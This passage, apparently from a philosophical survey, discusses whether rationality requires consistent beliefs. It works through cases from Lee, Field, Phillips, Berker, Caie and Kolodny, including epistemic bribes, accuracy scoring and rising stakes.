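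Lee (2020) develops this idea in *The Real Myth of Coherence* by imagining someone who says that God exists and also that God does not exist. This person agrees that the two claims cannot both be true but insists that they believe both. This is hard to understand, though it would be easy if they were only assuming both claims for the sake of argument. The badness of the beliefs does not explain the difficulty, because we have no trouble understanding someone who intends to do something terrible. Lee concludes that people cannot have contradictory beliefs while using both to answer a question or decide what to do.

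A person can still hold contradictory beliefs when those beliefs belong to separate fragments. In Broome's example, someone who now keeps the whisky behind the fridge still heads for the bedroom, where they used to keep it, unless they think first.

Lee argues that the requirement of consistency doesn't apply to people like this. Suppose you have good evidence that Xiao lives in apartment 502, and you would say so if you heard his name. But when someone asks who lives in 502, you can't remember. While you are busy reading an important document, the building manager mentions that the person in 502 is not Xiao. You nod and read on. You now have contradictory beliefs, but nobody could fairly have expected you to notice. Lee compares this with failing to hear a drowning child because you are listening to loud music on headphones, when you had no reason to expect an emergency.

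Lee holds that irrationality always leaves a person open to criticism. Since you are not open to criticism for your beliefs about 502, Lee infers that you are not irrational and have broken no requirement. So people who are using both beliefs cannot violate the requirement, and it doesn't apply to anyone who isn't using both. Lee concludes that the requirement only describes how belief works and is not a norm.

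The argument's weak point is its assumption that irrationality always deserves criticism. A driver who misses a hidden stop sign has broken a rule but has an excuse, and the same could be true of you in the apartment example. Lee acknowledges that the argument depends on this view of irrationality.

In Worsnip's version of the constitutive account, people who are fully aware of incoherent attitudes are disposed to revise at least one of them, and this disposition is part of what it is to have such attitudes. People often lack full awareness, so they can still be incoherent, which leaves room for a norm. But dialetheists, who think that some contradictions are true, are a problem for both versions. Some of them think that "this sentence is false" is both true and false. They seem to believe this openly, they have no wish to revise it, and other people can understand their books.

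Even if an account of this kind is right about everyone else, it doesn't provide a reason to be consistent. A bachelor cannot be married, but that doesn't give him a reason to stay single. The account can explain why people rarely keep contradictory beliefs once they notice them. When Tom considers his two beliefs about the train together, he will probably find that he no longer has a settled view, and he will need evidence to form a new one.

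### When incoherence is the better response

Field, in *Embracing Incoherence*, argues that rationality sometimes permits incoherence and sometimes requires it. In two of the examples, Billy and Sanjay stay up all night reading conspiracy forums, and each acquires many false beliefs that fit together well. In the morning, each reads a BBC report that conflicts with these beliefs. Billy dismisses the report as misleading, so his beliefs remain coherent. Sanjay believes the report, notices the conflict and is puzzled.

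Sanjay is in a better position than Billy, who sees no problem, because Sanjay's puzzlement gives him a reason to re-examine what he read on the forums. Field thinks Sanjay is rational at that moment despite his inconsistent beliefs, though ideally he will go on to resolve the conflict.

It is less clear that Sanjay needs to be inconsistent to benefit. He could suspend judgement about the report instead of believing it. Field replies that people may not have that much control over their beliefs, and that if Sanjay suspended judgement only about the report, he would still favour the conspiracy theories over it. But he could also become less confident of the theories while he looked into them. He would then have the same reason to investigate without believing both sides.

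Even if Sanjay has to be inconsistent for a while, this shows only that inconsistency is useful as a warning. A fever can help a doctor discover an infection, but the patient still wants the fever to go away. Sanjay's conflict is a useful warning because at least one of his beliefs is false, a fault Kolodny's account already recognises.

Field's stronger claim, that rationality can require incoherence, concerns only level-incoherence. Suppose two students take a course in which an apparent expert teaches a false theory of what rationality requires. One ignores the arguments because the theory sounds silly. The other studies them carefully, finds no flaw and accepts the theory, but it is so counterintuitive that she fails to think as it recommends. Field holds that the second student has reasoned better, even though she doesn't think as she believes she should.

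Field holds that people should believe what their evidence supports about the requirements of rationality, and should also comply with the real requirements. If the evidence is misleading, doing both makes them level-incoherent. This is plausible for the student, who would otherwise have to reject a good teacher's arguments without a reason or start reasoning badly. But the student's beliefs, like Mabel's, could all be true together, so Field could be right about the student even if nobody should ever believe both a claim and its negation.

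### A requirement without a value

Field also uses Billy to argue that coherence is not valuable in itself. If it were, we should approve of how well Billy's beliefs fit together, even if we approved of nothing else about them. But the fit helps to keep him from the truth. Someone who thinks consistency has final value could reply that it is a small good, outweighed by Billy's errors. But it is hard to see even a small good in how easily his beliefs let him dismiss the BBC.

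On one view, consistency is required even though it isn't good, just as we may be required to keep a promise to a dead friend even though keeping it isn't good. The example of Billy does not refute this view, because he could meet a requirement by avoiding contradictions and still gain nothing.

If consistency had final value, people would have some reason to promote it, perhaps by helping others remove harmless contradictions or by giving up some true beliefs to avoid a contradiction. A requirement of consistency can limit what each person may believe without giving anyone a reason to increase the amount of consistency in the world.

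Recent work on coherence makes it harder to defend the view that consistency has final value. Risberg and Fogal, who explain coherence by the support that attitudes give one another, object that the most popular theories make coherence too easy. Theories based on wide-scope requirements and theories based on guaranteed failures both count attitudes as coherent as long as they are not incoherent. If this objection is right, people may admire a coherent view of the world because its parts support each other, and the value of such a view would not show that consistency itself is valuable. Billy's case suggests that mutual support is not always good either, because it makes his errors harder to correct.

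Those who think consistency is required, but not because it is valuable, still have to explain why the requirement binds us. A promise is made to someone, which helps to explain why it binds, but the man with the atlases doesn't owe it to anyone to settle on one figure for the length of the river. The main support for the requirement is the judgement that he has still made a mistake. Kolodny can explain that judgement with a norm that most people already accept, that beliefs should be supported by enough evidence. To show that this explanation is inadequate, Broome and Worsnip would need a case in which someone's evidence permitted each of two contradictory beliefs, but holding both was still wrong.

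## Cases on which the accounts disagree

The accounts agree about most contradictions, so most don't help us choose between them. All of the accounts imply, for example, that Tom should find out when the last train leaves. They disagree only in less ordinary cases, where a contradiction does no harm or brings some benefit. The table shows what the simplest version of each account implies. The last column covers Kolodny's view that beliefs should follow the evidence and that no separate norm requires consistency.

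| Case | Means to truth | Means to action | Required in its own right | Evidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone pays a person to believe a contradiction | A fault | Worth it for enough money | A fault | At least one bad belief |
| One contradiction would bring many true beliefs | Worth it | Worth it if the truths are useful | A fault | At least one bad belief |
| No decision will ever depend on the contradiction | A fault | No fault | A fault | At least one bad belief |
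| A great deal depends on the contradiction | No worse than usual | Much worse than usual | No worse than usual | No worse than usual |

The same people are at fault in every row under both of the last two accounts. These accounts differ over whether someone with contradictory beliefs has a second fault besides holding an unsupported belief, and none of these cases can settle that. The cases are a better test of the two accounts on which consistency is a means to something else.

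### A reward for contradictory beliefs

Phillips imagines a mad scientist who offers someone a reward if a brain scan detects both the belief that seven is prime and the belief that it is not. Suppose the reward is £10,000 and Clare could acquire both beliefs, perhaps by keeping them in separate fragments of her mind.

If consistency matters only because it helps people get what they want, she should do it. She rarely needs to know whether seven is prime, and she could do a lot with the money. This advice is hard to fault. If the money would pay for an operation, her friends would hope the scan went well.

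People who hold the other accounts can hope so too. Phillips distinguishes whether believing a contradiction is prudent from whether it is epistemically rational, and someone can think it is prudent but not epistemically rational.

Even those who think consistency is required in its own right may find that Clare faces conflicting requirements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* distinguishes what would make a person's attitudes and actions cohere from what the person has reason to do. If Clare intends to get the money and knows that only contradictory beliefs will earn it, her intentions are coherent only if she also intends to acquire those beliefs. She can keep her intentions coherent and her beliefs consistent by giving up on the money, but it doesn't follow that she should. A defender of the consistency requirement can accept that it is sometimes good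 to be irrational.

The remaining disagreement is about the beliefs themselves. If someone asked Clare why she thought seven was not prime, "because I was offered £10,000" would explain how she came to believe it but would not support it. Instrumentalists can agree, since they distinguish what a norm requires from why anyone should follow it. They can say Clare breaks the norm against contradictory beliefs but has much more reason to break it than to follow it. Their opponents think the money does not change how bad her beliefs are, as beliefs.

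### One contradiction for many truths

In Phillips's own version, the scientist rewards Clare with a drug that greatly improves her powers of deduction. Suppose a true belief is worth 1 and a false one −2. Clare already believes that seven is prime, so adding the belief that it isn't lowers her total by 2. If the drug lets her work out 500 new truths, she gains 498 overall. Someone who values consistency only as a means to truth therefore seems committed to recommending that she believe the contradiction.

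Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, argues that such trade-offs are never acceptable. One of Berker's cases goes back to the philosopher Roderick Firth. An atheist scientist wants a grant from a religious organisation that funds only believers, but is too bad a liar to pretend to be one. With the grant, the scientist would make many discoveries and correct many errors. Berker thinks most people will agree that a belief in God formed for this reason would not be justified, however many true beliefs it led to.

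Berker compares this with an objection to utilitarianism. A doctor who kills one healthy patient to give organs to five others ignores the separateness of persons, because the benefit to the five doesn't make up for what the doctor does to the one. Berker argues that propositions are separate in a similar way, so whether a person is justified in believing one thing does not depend on how that belief would affect their beliefs about other things. In ethics, almost everyone accepts some trade-offs between people, but Berker thinks no trade-off between propositions can justify a belief.

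A veritist could reply that we should count only the truths a person has now, or that we should exclude truths that a belief merely causes. Berker finds both restrictions arbitrary. People who deliberate want to reach the truth by the time they finish, so they evidently care about future beliefs. The restrictions also don't remove every trade-off. Berker imagines a man who pulls petals off a daisy and concludes that a woman loves him. The man is also extremely good at observing his own mind, so at the same moment he forms true beliefs about what he believes and when and how he formed the belief. If he forms five beliefs about each belief, and continues for three levels, he gets 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 truths in return for one baseless belief.

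Berker's objection also applies to the view that consistency has final value. Suppose the scientist offers to remove ten of Clare's other contradictions if she adopts the one about seven. If consistent beliefs are good in themselves, she should accept, because she would have more of what is good. Someone who thinks consistency is a requirement can say she should refuse, just as many people think it wrong to break one promise so that others will keep ten.

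The objection is strong against anyone who says that the daisy belief is justified. A veritist could instead hold that Clare's bargain is good for her as a seeker of truth, while her belief that seven is not prime remains bad. But then something other than the total number of truths must make it bad. The *Counterfactualism Handout*, which defends a norm that critics accuse of permitting such bargains, calls them "epistemic bribes". The name fits the intuition that what Clare gets in return for a bad belief doesn't make it a good one.

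### What counts as a possible set of beliefs

Phillips thinks the truth account can avoid recommending the bargain. The norm "believe as many truths and as few falsehoods as possible" combines a ranking of sets of beliefs with a range of sets that count as possible. The scientist's offer creates a conflict only if the range includes the beliefs Clare would have after taking the drug but excludes those same beliefs without the error about seven.

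Neither of the obvious ranges does this. If every logically possible set counts, the set without the error is available, and it beats the scientist's. If only the sets Clare could reach by her own reasoning count, the scientist's set is not available.

Both ranges have drawbacks. The first would require Clare to know everything, and the second would excuse bad reasoners from reasoning any better. Phillips prefers a range that includes whatever good reasoning could reach from Clare's evidence, even if she is not clever enough to do the reasoning. On this view, she ought to work out the 500 truths without the drug or the contradiction. If she can't, she falls short of the standard, but she would also fall short if she took the offer. Phillips compares this with checkers, in which a player aims to remove the other side's pieces but doesn't play well by sweeping them onto the floor.

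The reply has to change if the scientist offers Clare new evidence instead of a drug, because she couldn't get that evidence by reasoning. Phillips rules out this offer too, arguing that rational belief is a matter of reasoning well, not of acquiring evidence by any means necessary.

That seems right about rational belief, but it changes the account. The rules of checkers determine which moves are legal, but the value of truth doesn't explain why an effective way of getting it should count as cheating. Phillips gets the restriction against cheating from the idea of good reasoning. But good reasoning from the evidence never supports both a claim and its negation, so anyone who accepts the restriction can already explain what is wrong with Clare's beliefs, and Kolodny would explain it the same way. With this refinement, the truth account no longer disagrees with the evidence account about Clare,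 though the two differ over whether to call the result a norm of consistency or a by-product of reasoning well.

### Beliefs that change the facts

The philosopher Hilary Greaves described a case in which a bad belief improves accuracy by changing what happens. Emily sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten other children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and the more confident she is that the first child is there, the less likely they are to come out. Each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out if her credence is 1, and is certain to come out if it is 0.

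If each of the eleven claims counts once and Emily has a credence of 1 that there is a child in front of her, her lowest expected Brier penalty is 2.5. The best she can do is to have a credence of 0.5 in each claim about the other ten children, which adds an expected penalty of 0.25 per child. If she is instead certain that the child in front of her isn't there, she gets a penalty of 1 for that mistake and none for the other children, so she would be more accurate overall if she disbelieved what she sees.

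Emily wouldn't break any law of probability by doing this, so her case isn't about coherence. But it is a problem for anyone who explains epistemic norms by the accuracy they produce, whether the norm is to be coherent or to follow the evidence.

Michael Caie found a case in which accuracy conflicts with coherence itself. In Phillips's version, John considers this sentence: "John currently has a credence of 0.5 or less in this sentence." If his credence is 0.5 or less, the sentence is true, and if it is higher, the sentence is false. Here are three of his options:

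| Credence in the sentence | Credence in its negation | Is the sentence true? | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | Yes | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | No | 1.125 |

The first row is the best that John can do with coherent credences, and the incoherent pair in the second row does better. (Phillips gives 1 instead of 0 for the second credence in that row, but this must be a slip, because the negation is false.)

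Joyce's theorem still holds. If the truth of the sentence stayed the same, credences of 0.75 and 0.25 would beat the incoherent pair by 0.125 whether the sentence was true or false. But John can't benefit from this, because adopting those credences would make the sentence false. Caie thinks it matters more whether John could be sure of doing better by actually changing his credences.

The practical account gives no more support to coherence here. Someone who understands the sentence can buy a £1 bet on it from John for 50p and be certain to win, which costs John 50p. If his credence in the negation is also 0.5, they can sell him a worthless bet on the negation for another 50p. The coherent credences would cost him £1 and the incoherent ones only 50p.

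Carr (2019) concludes that the accuracy arguments for coherence work only on a theory that does not judge credences by their consequences. Such a theory is a reasonable way to understand the search for truth. People who wonder whether it is raining want their beliefs to match the weather, and would not think they had done better if their beliefs changed the weather to match. On this understanding, Emily should believe that the child is there. But accuracy is then a standard that beliefs have to meet, which fits less well with the idea that people are coherent in order to bring about more accuracy.

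Phillips also mentions the option of saying that nobody should have any credence in a sentence like John's, which would remove the conflict between accuracy and coherence. This wouldn't help with Emily's case, since whether a child is playing on the grass is an ordinary question.

### A contradiction on which no decision will ever depend

The man with the two atlases might still have a practical reason to sort out his beliefs, since he might one day talk about the river or become careless about other things. To rule out these possibilities, suppose he reads the atlases on the last evening of his life and tells no one about them.

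Only the account on which consistency is a means to successful action finds nothing wrong with his beliefs.

Most people would probably say that he has made a mistake and that it doesn't matter. The second judgement is compatible with the accounts on which he is at fault, because a fault can be trivial. The first is more awkward for instrumentalists, who can agree that he has a false belief but have to treat this as a description of him, like his height, and not as a criticism. To most people, however, "that's false" sounds like an objection to a belief, even on the last evening of someone's life.

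Refined versions of the practical account do not change this verdict, because neither a goal that matters to almost everyone nor a community's interest in reliable informants has anything to do with him any longer. The accounts still disagree about this case, but now only about whether a false belief can be a fault when it affects nothing else.

### Is it useful to be in the habit of consistency?

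An instrumentalist can get closer to the other accounts by valuing a general habit of consistency, much as Leite values general policies of belief. On this view, Clare should turn down small bribes, because someone who contradicts herself for a few pounds may do it again in other cases. The man with the atlases should have resolved his contradiction if he noticed it in middle age, when he still had years of other decisions ahead of him.

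Veritists can make the same move. Phillips considers a norm of following whatever requirements generally lead to truth, and thinks one could still invent cases in which this norm required believing a contradiction. But these cases would be so strange that they might not weaken the ordinary conviction that it is wrong to believe contradictions. Phillips also points out that a sceptic could explain this conviction away. If consistency is a useful rule of thumb, people may have come to apply it even where it does no good.

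Berker doubts that we can avoid objectionable trade-offs by judging habits instead of single beliefs. Suppose that whenever someone considers a whole number, they believe it isn't prime. They will be right about 75 of the first 100 numbers and about 92% of the first million, and this percentage approaches 100% as the range grows. Yet this record does not justify their belief that seven isn't prime. Similarly, a habit of removing contradictions might be very useful without justifying every change of mind it causes.

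Kolodny questioned the value of the habit of consistency in *Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?*, and his earlier paper *Why be rational* (2005) suggests one reason for doubt. He argues there that the pressure people feel to be rational comes from their beliefs about what they have reason to think or do. On this view, when the museum visitor notices her contradiction, she feels she must change her mind because she sees that she lacks a good enough reason for at least one of the two beliefs. If Kolodny is right, a habit of responding to reasons would do everything a habit of consistency is supposed to do. It would also be safer, because someone who cares only about consistency might drop the wrong belief.

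How great this danger is depends on how people choose. Suppose again that the evidence makes it 95% likely that the museum opens on Mondays, and that a true belief is worth 1 and a false one −2:

| What the visitor does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Keeps both beliefs | −1 |
| Drops one at random | −0.5 |
| Drops both | 0 |
| Checks the evidence and keeps the belief it supports | 0.85 |
| Keeps the belief she prefers, which is the unsupported one | −1.85 |

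Even dropping a belief at random halves her expected loss, however strong the evidence is, because believing both is certain to score −1 and she keeps each belief half the time. So a crude habit of consistency is better than none, which counts against Kolodny. But people like Billy, with his conspiracy theories, tend to keep the belief they already like rather than choose at random, and the last row shows that this can be worse than keeping both.

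The most useful habit is therefore to look at the evidence again whenever one notices that one's beliefs conflict. Kolodny can recommend this too, since it is a habit of following the evidence and treating contradictions as a warning. An instrumentalist may call it a habit of consistency, but the difference is mostly in wording.

The accounts still disagree about single lapses. Someone may have excellent reason to acquire a habit and still have no reason to act on it when nothing is at stake and a lapse would not weaken the habit. A driver who always signals before turning has a good habit, but signalling on an empty private road serves no purpose. If we should be consistent only because consistency is useful, we likewise have no reason to avoid a harmless contradiction. Those who think that consistency is required in its own right deny this, and so do veritists, who see a loss in every false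 belief.

### Should the demand for consistency grow with the stakes?

Suppose a nurse reads in one record that a patient is allergic to penicillin and in another that he isn't, and believes both. This seems much worse than holding contradictory beliefs about a river.

Every account can explain part of the difference, because how much effort someone should put into resolving a contradiction depends on the loss it might cause. Resolving a contradiction is worth about 5p if it has one chance in a thousand of causing a £50 loss, but £500 if it has one chance in ten of causing a £5,000 loss.

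It is less clear whether the norm against holding both beliefs also becomes stronger. An instrumentalist will say that it does, since the nurse has more to lose. On the other accounts, her beliefs are no more contradictory than the ones about the river, and the evidence supports them no better. A defender of the requirement can therefore say that the nurse commits the same fault where it is more dangerous, just as breaking one promise can do more harm than breaking another that is equally binding.

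For larger sets of beliefs, the stakes can change the verdict. Suppose an error counts w times as much as a truth. Raising w from 4 to 99 raises the threshold for belief from 80% to 99%. An inconsistent set whose members all exceed this threshold must then have at least 101 claims, rather than at least six.

Suppose a pharmacist knows that exactly one of 50 labels is wrong, so each is 98% likely to be right. If w is 4, she may believe all of them. If a mistake could kill someone and she sets w at 99, she should believe none of them until she has checked. On this version, the truth account does require more consistency as the stakes rise, but only because how bad an error is depends on the harm it could do, which brings the account close to the practical one.

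### A contradiction that one cannot yet resolve

If the nurse cannot reach anyone who knows about the allergy, she should stop believing either record and give a different antibiotic. All four accounts support this. She can plan on the assumption that the patient is allergic without believing it.

Berker discusses a harder case, in which someone is considering a philosophical paradox made up of three claims that seem equally convincing. A friend who knows the answer says that exactly one is false. After a few frustrating minutes, the person gives up and goes back to believing all three. Berker thinks this is unjustified, and that the person should suspend judgement about all three until one looks less plausible than the others. But Berker argues that a veritist may have to approve of believing all three, since two of the beliefs are true.

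That depends on how bad an error is. Believing all three scores 2 − w, so suspending judgement is better if w is above 2. Berker anticipates this answer and replies that we could add more claims to the paradox. With six claims and w = 4, for example, believing all of them scores 1.

However, Berker's verdict becomes less convincing when the paradox has more claims. Littlejohn's case has the same structure, but with 100 letters from trusted relatives. A reliable source says that exactly one letter is wrong, yet it still seems reasonable to believe each of them. Berker distinguishes the paradox from the author's preface by saying that the author has only inductive evidence of an error, but that would not distinguish the paradox from the letters. A simpler explanation is that each of the paradox's three claims is only two thirds likely to be true, which isn't enough for belief.

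The requirement of consistency gives the person with the paradox little help. They could satisfy it by dropping one of the three claims at random, but with w = 4 the two they kept would have an expected score of about −1.33, which is worse than believing nothing. In other cases, dropping one belief is the right response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who believes that they are a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that they have overcooked the eggs. The second belief is clearly the weakest, so this person can drop it and has no need to suspend judgement about whether the eggs are overcooked. Whether to drop one belief or suspend judgement on all of them depends on the evidence. Defenders of the requirement can accept this, because they never claimed that consistency was the only standard.

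### May others criticise a harmless contradiction?

People often point out inconsistencies to show that someone is being irrational. In *Rationality and Normativity*, Brunero gives the example of telling someone that their theological beliefs are full of inconsistencies, along with the example of telling someone else that their beliefs about an election are wishful thinking.

Criticism can mean several things. Telling the man with the atlases that his two figures conflict is acceptable on any account. He may not have noticed, and usually neither he nor his critic can be sure that the conflict is harmless. Saying that he has made a mistake is acceptable to everyone except, perhaps, an instrumentalist who knows that the conflict is harmless. Blaming him or insisting that he resolve the conflict would be excessive on most versions of any account, since even someone who thinks he has broken a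 requirement can regard it as none of their business.

If Kolodny is right about where the pressure to be rational comes from, good criticism of this kind doesn't need to mention consistency. The critic can show the man both atlases and ask which he trusts. He will probably see that he has no good reason to believe either, and change his mind because of that.

On a social account like Hannon and Woodard's, an instrumentalist may also have a reason to criticise harmless contradictions, because criticism helps maintain a useful dislike of contradictions. But the critic's reason to speak need not give the man a reason to change his beliefs. Hannon and Woodard can accept this, but others will find it unfair to criticise a man for not doing something that, on the critic's own theory, he had no reason to do.
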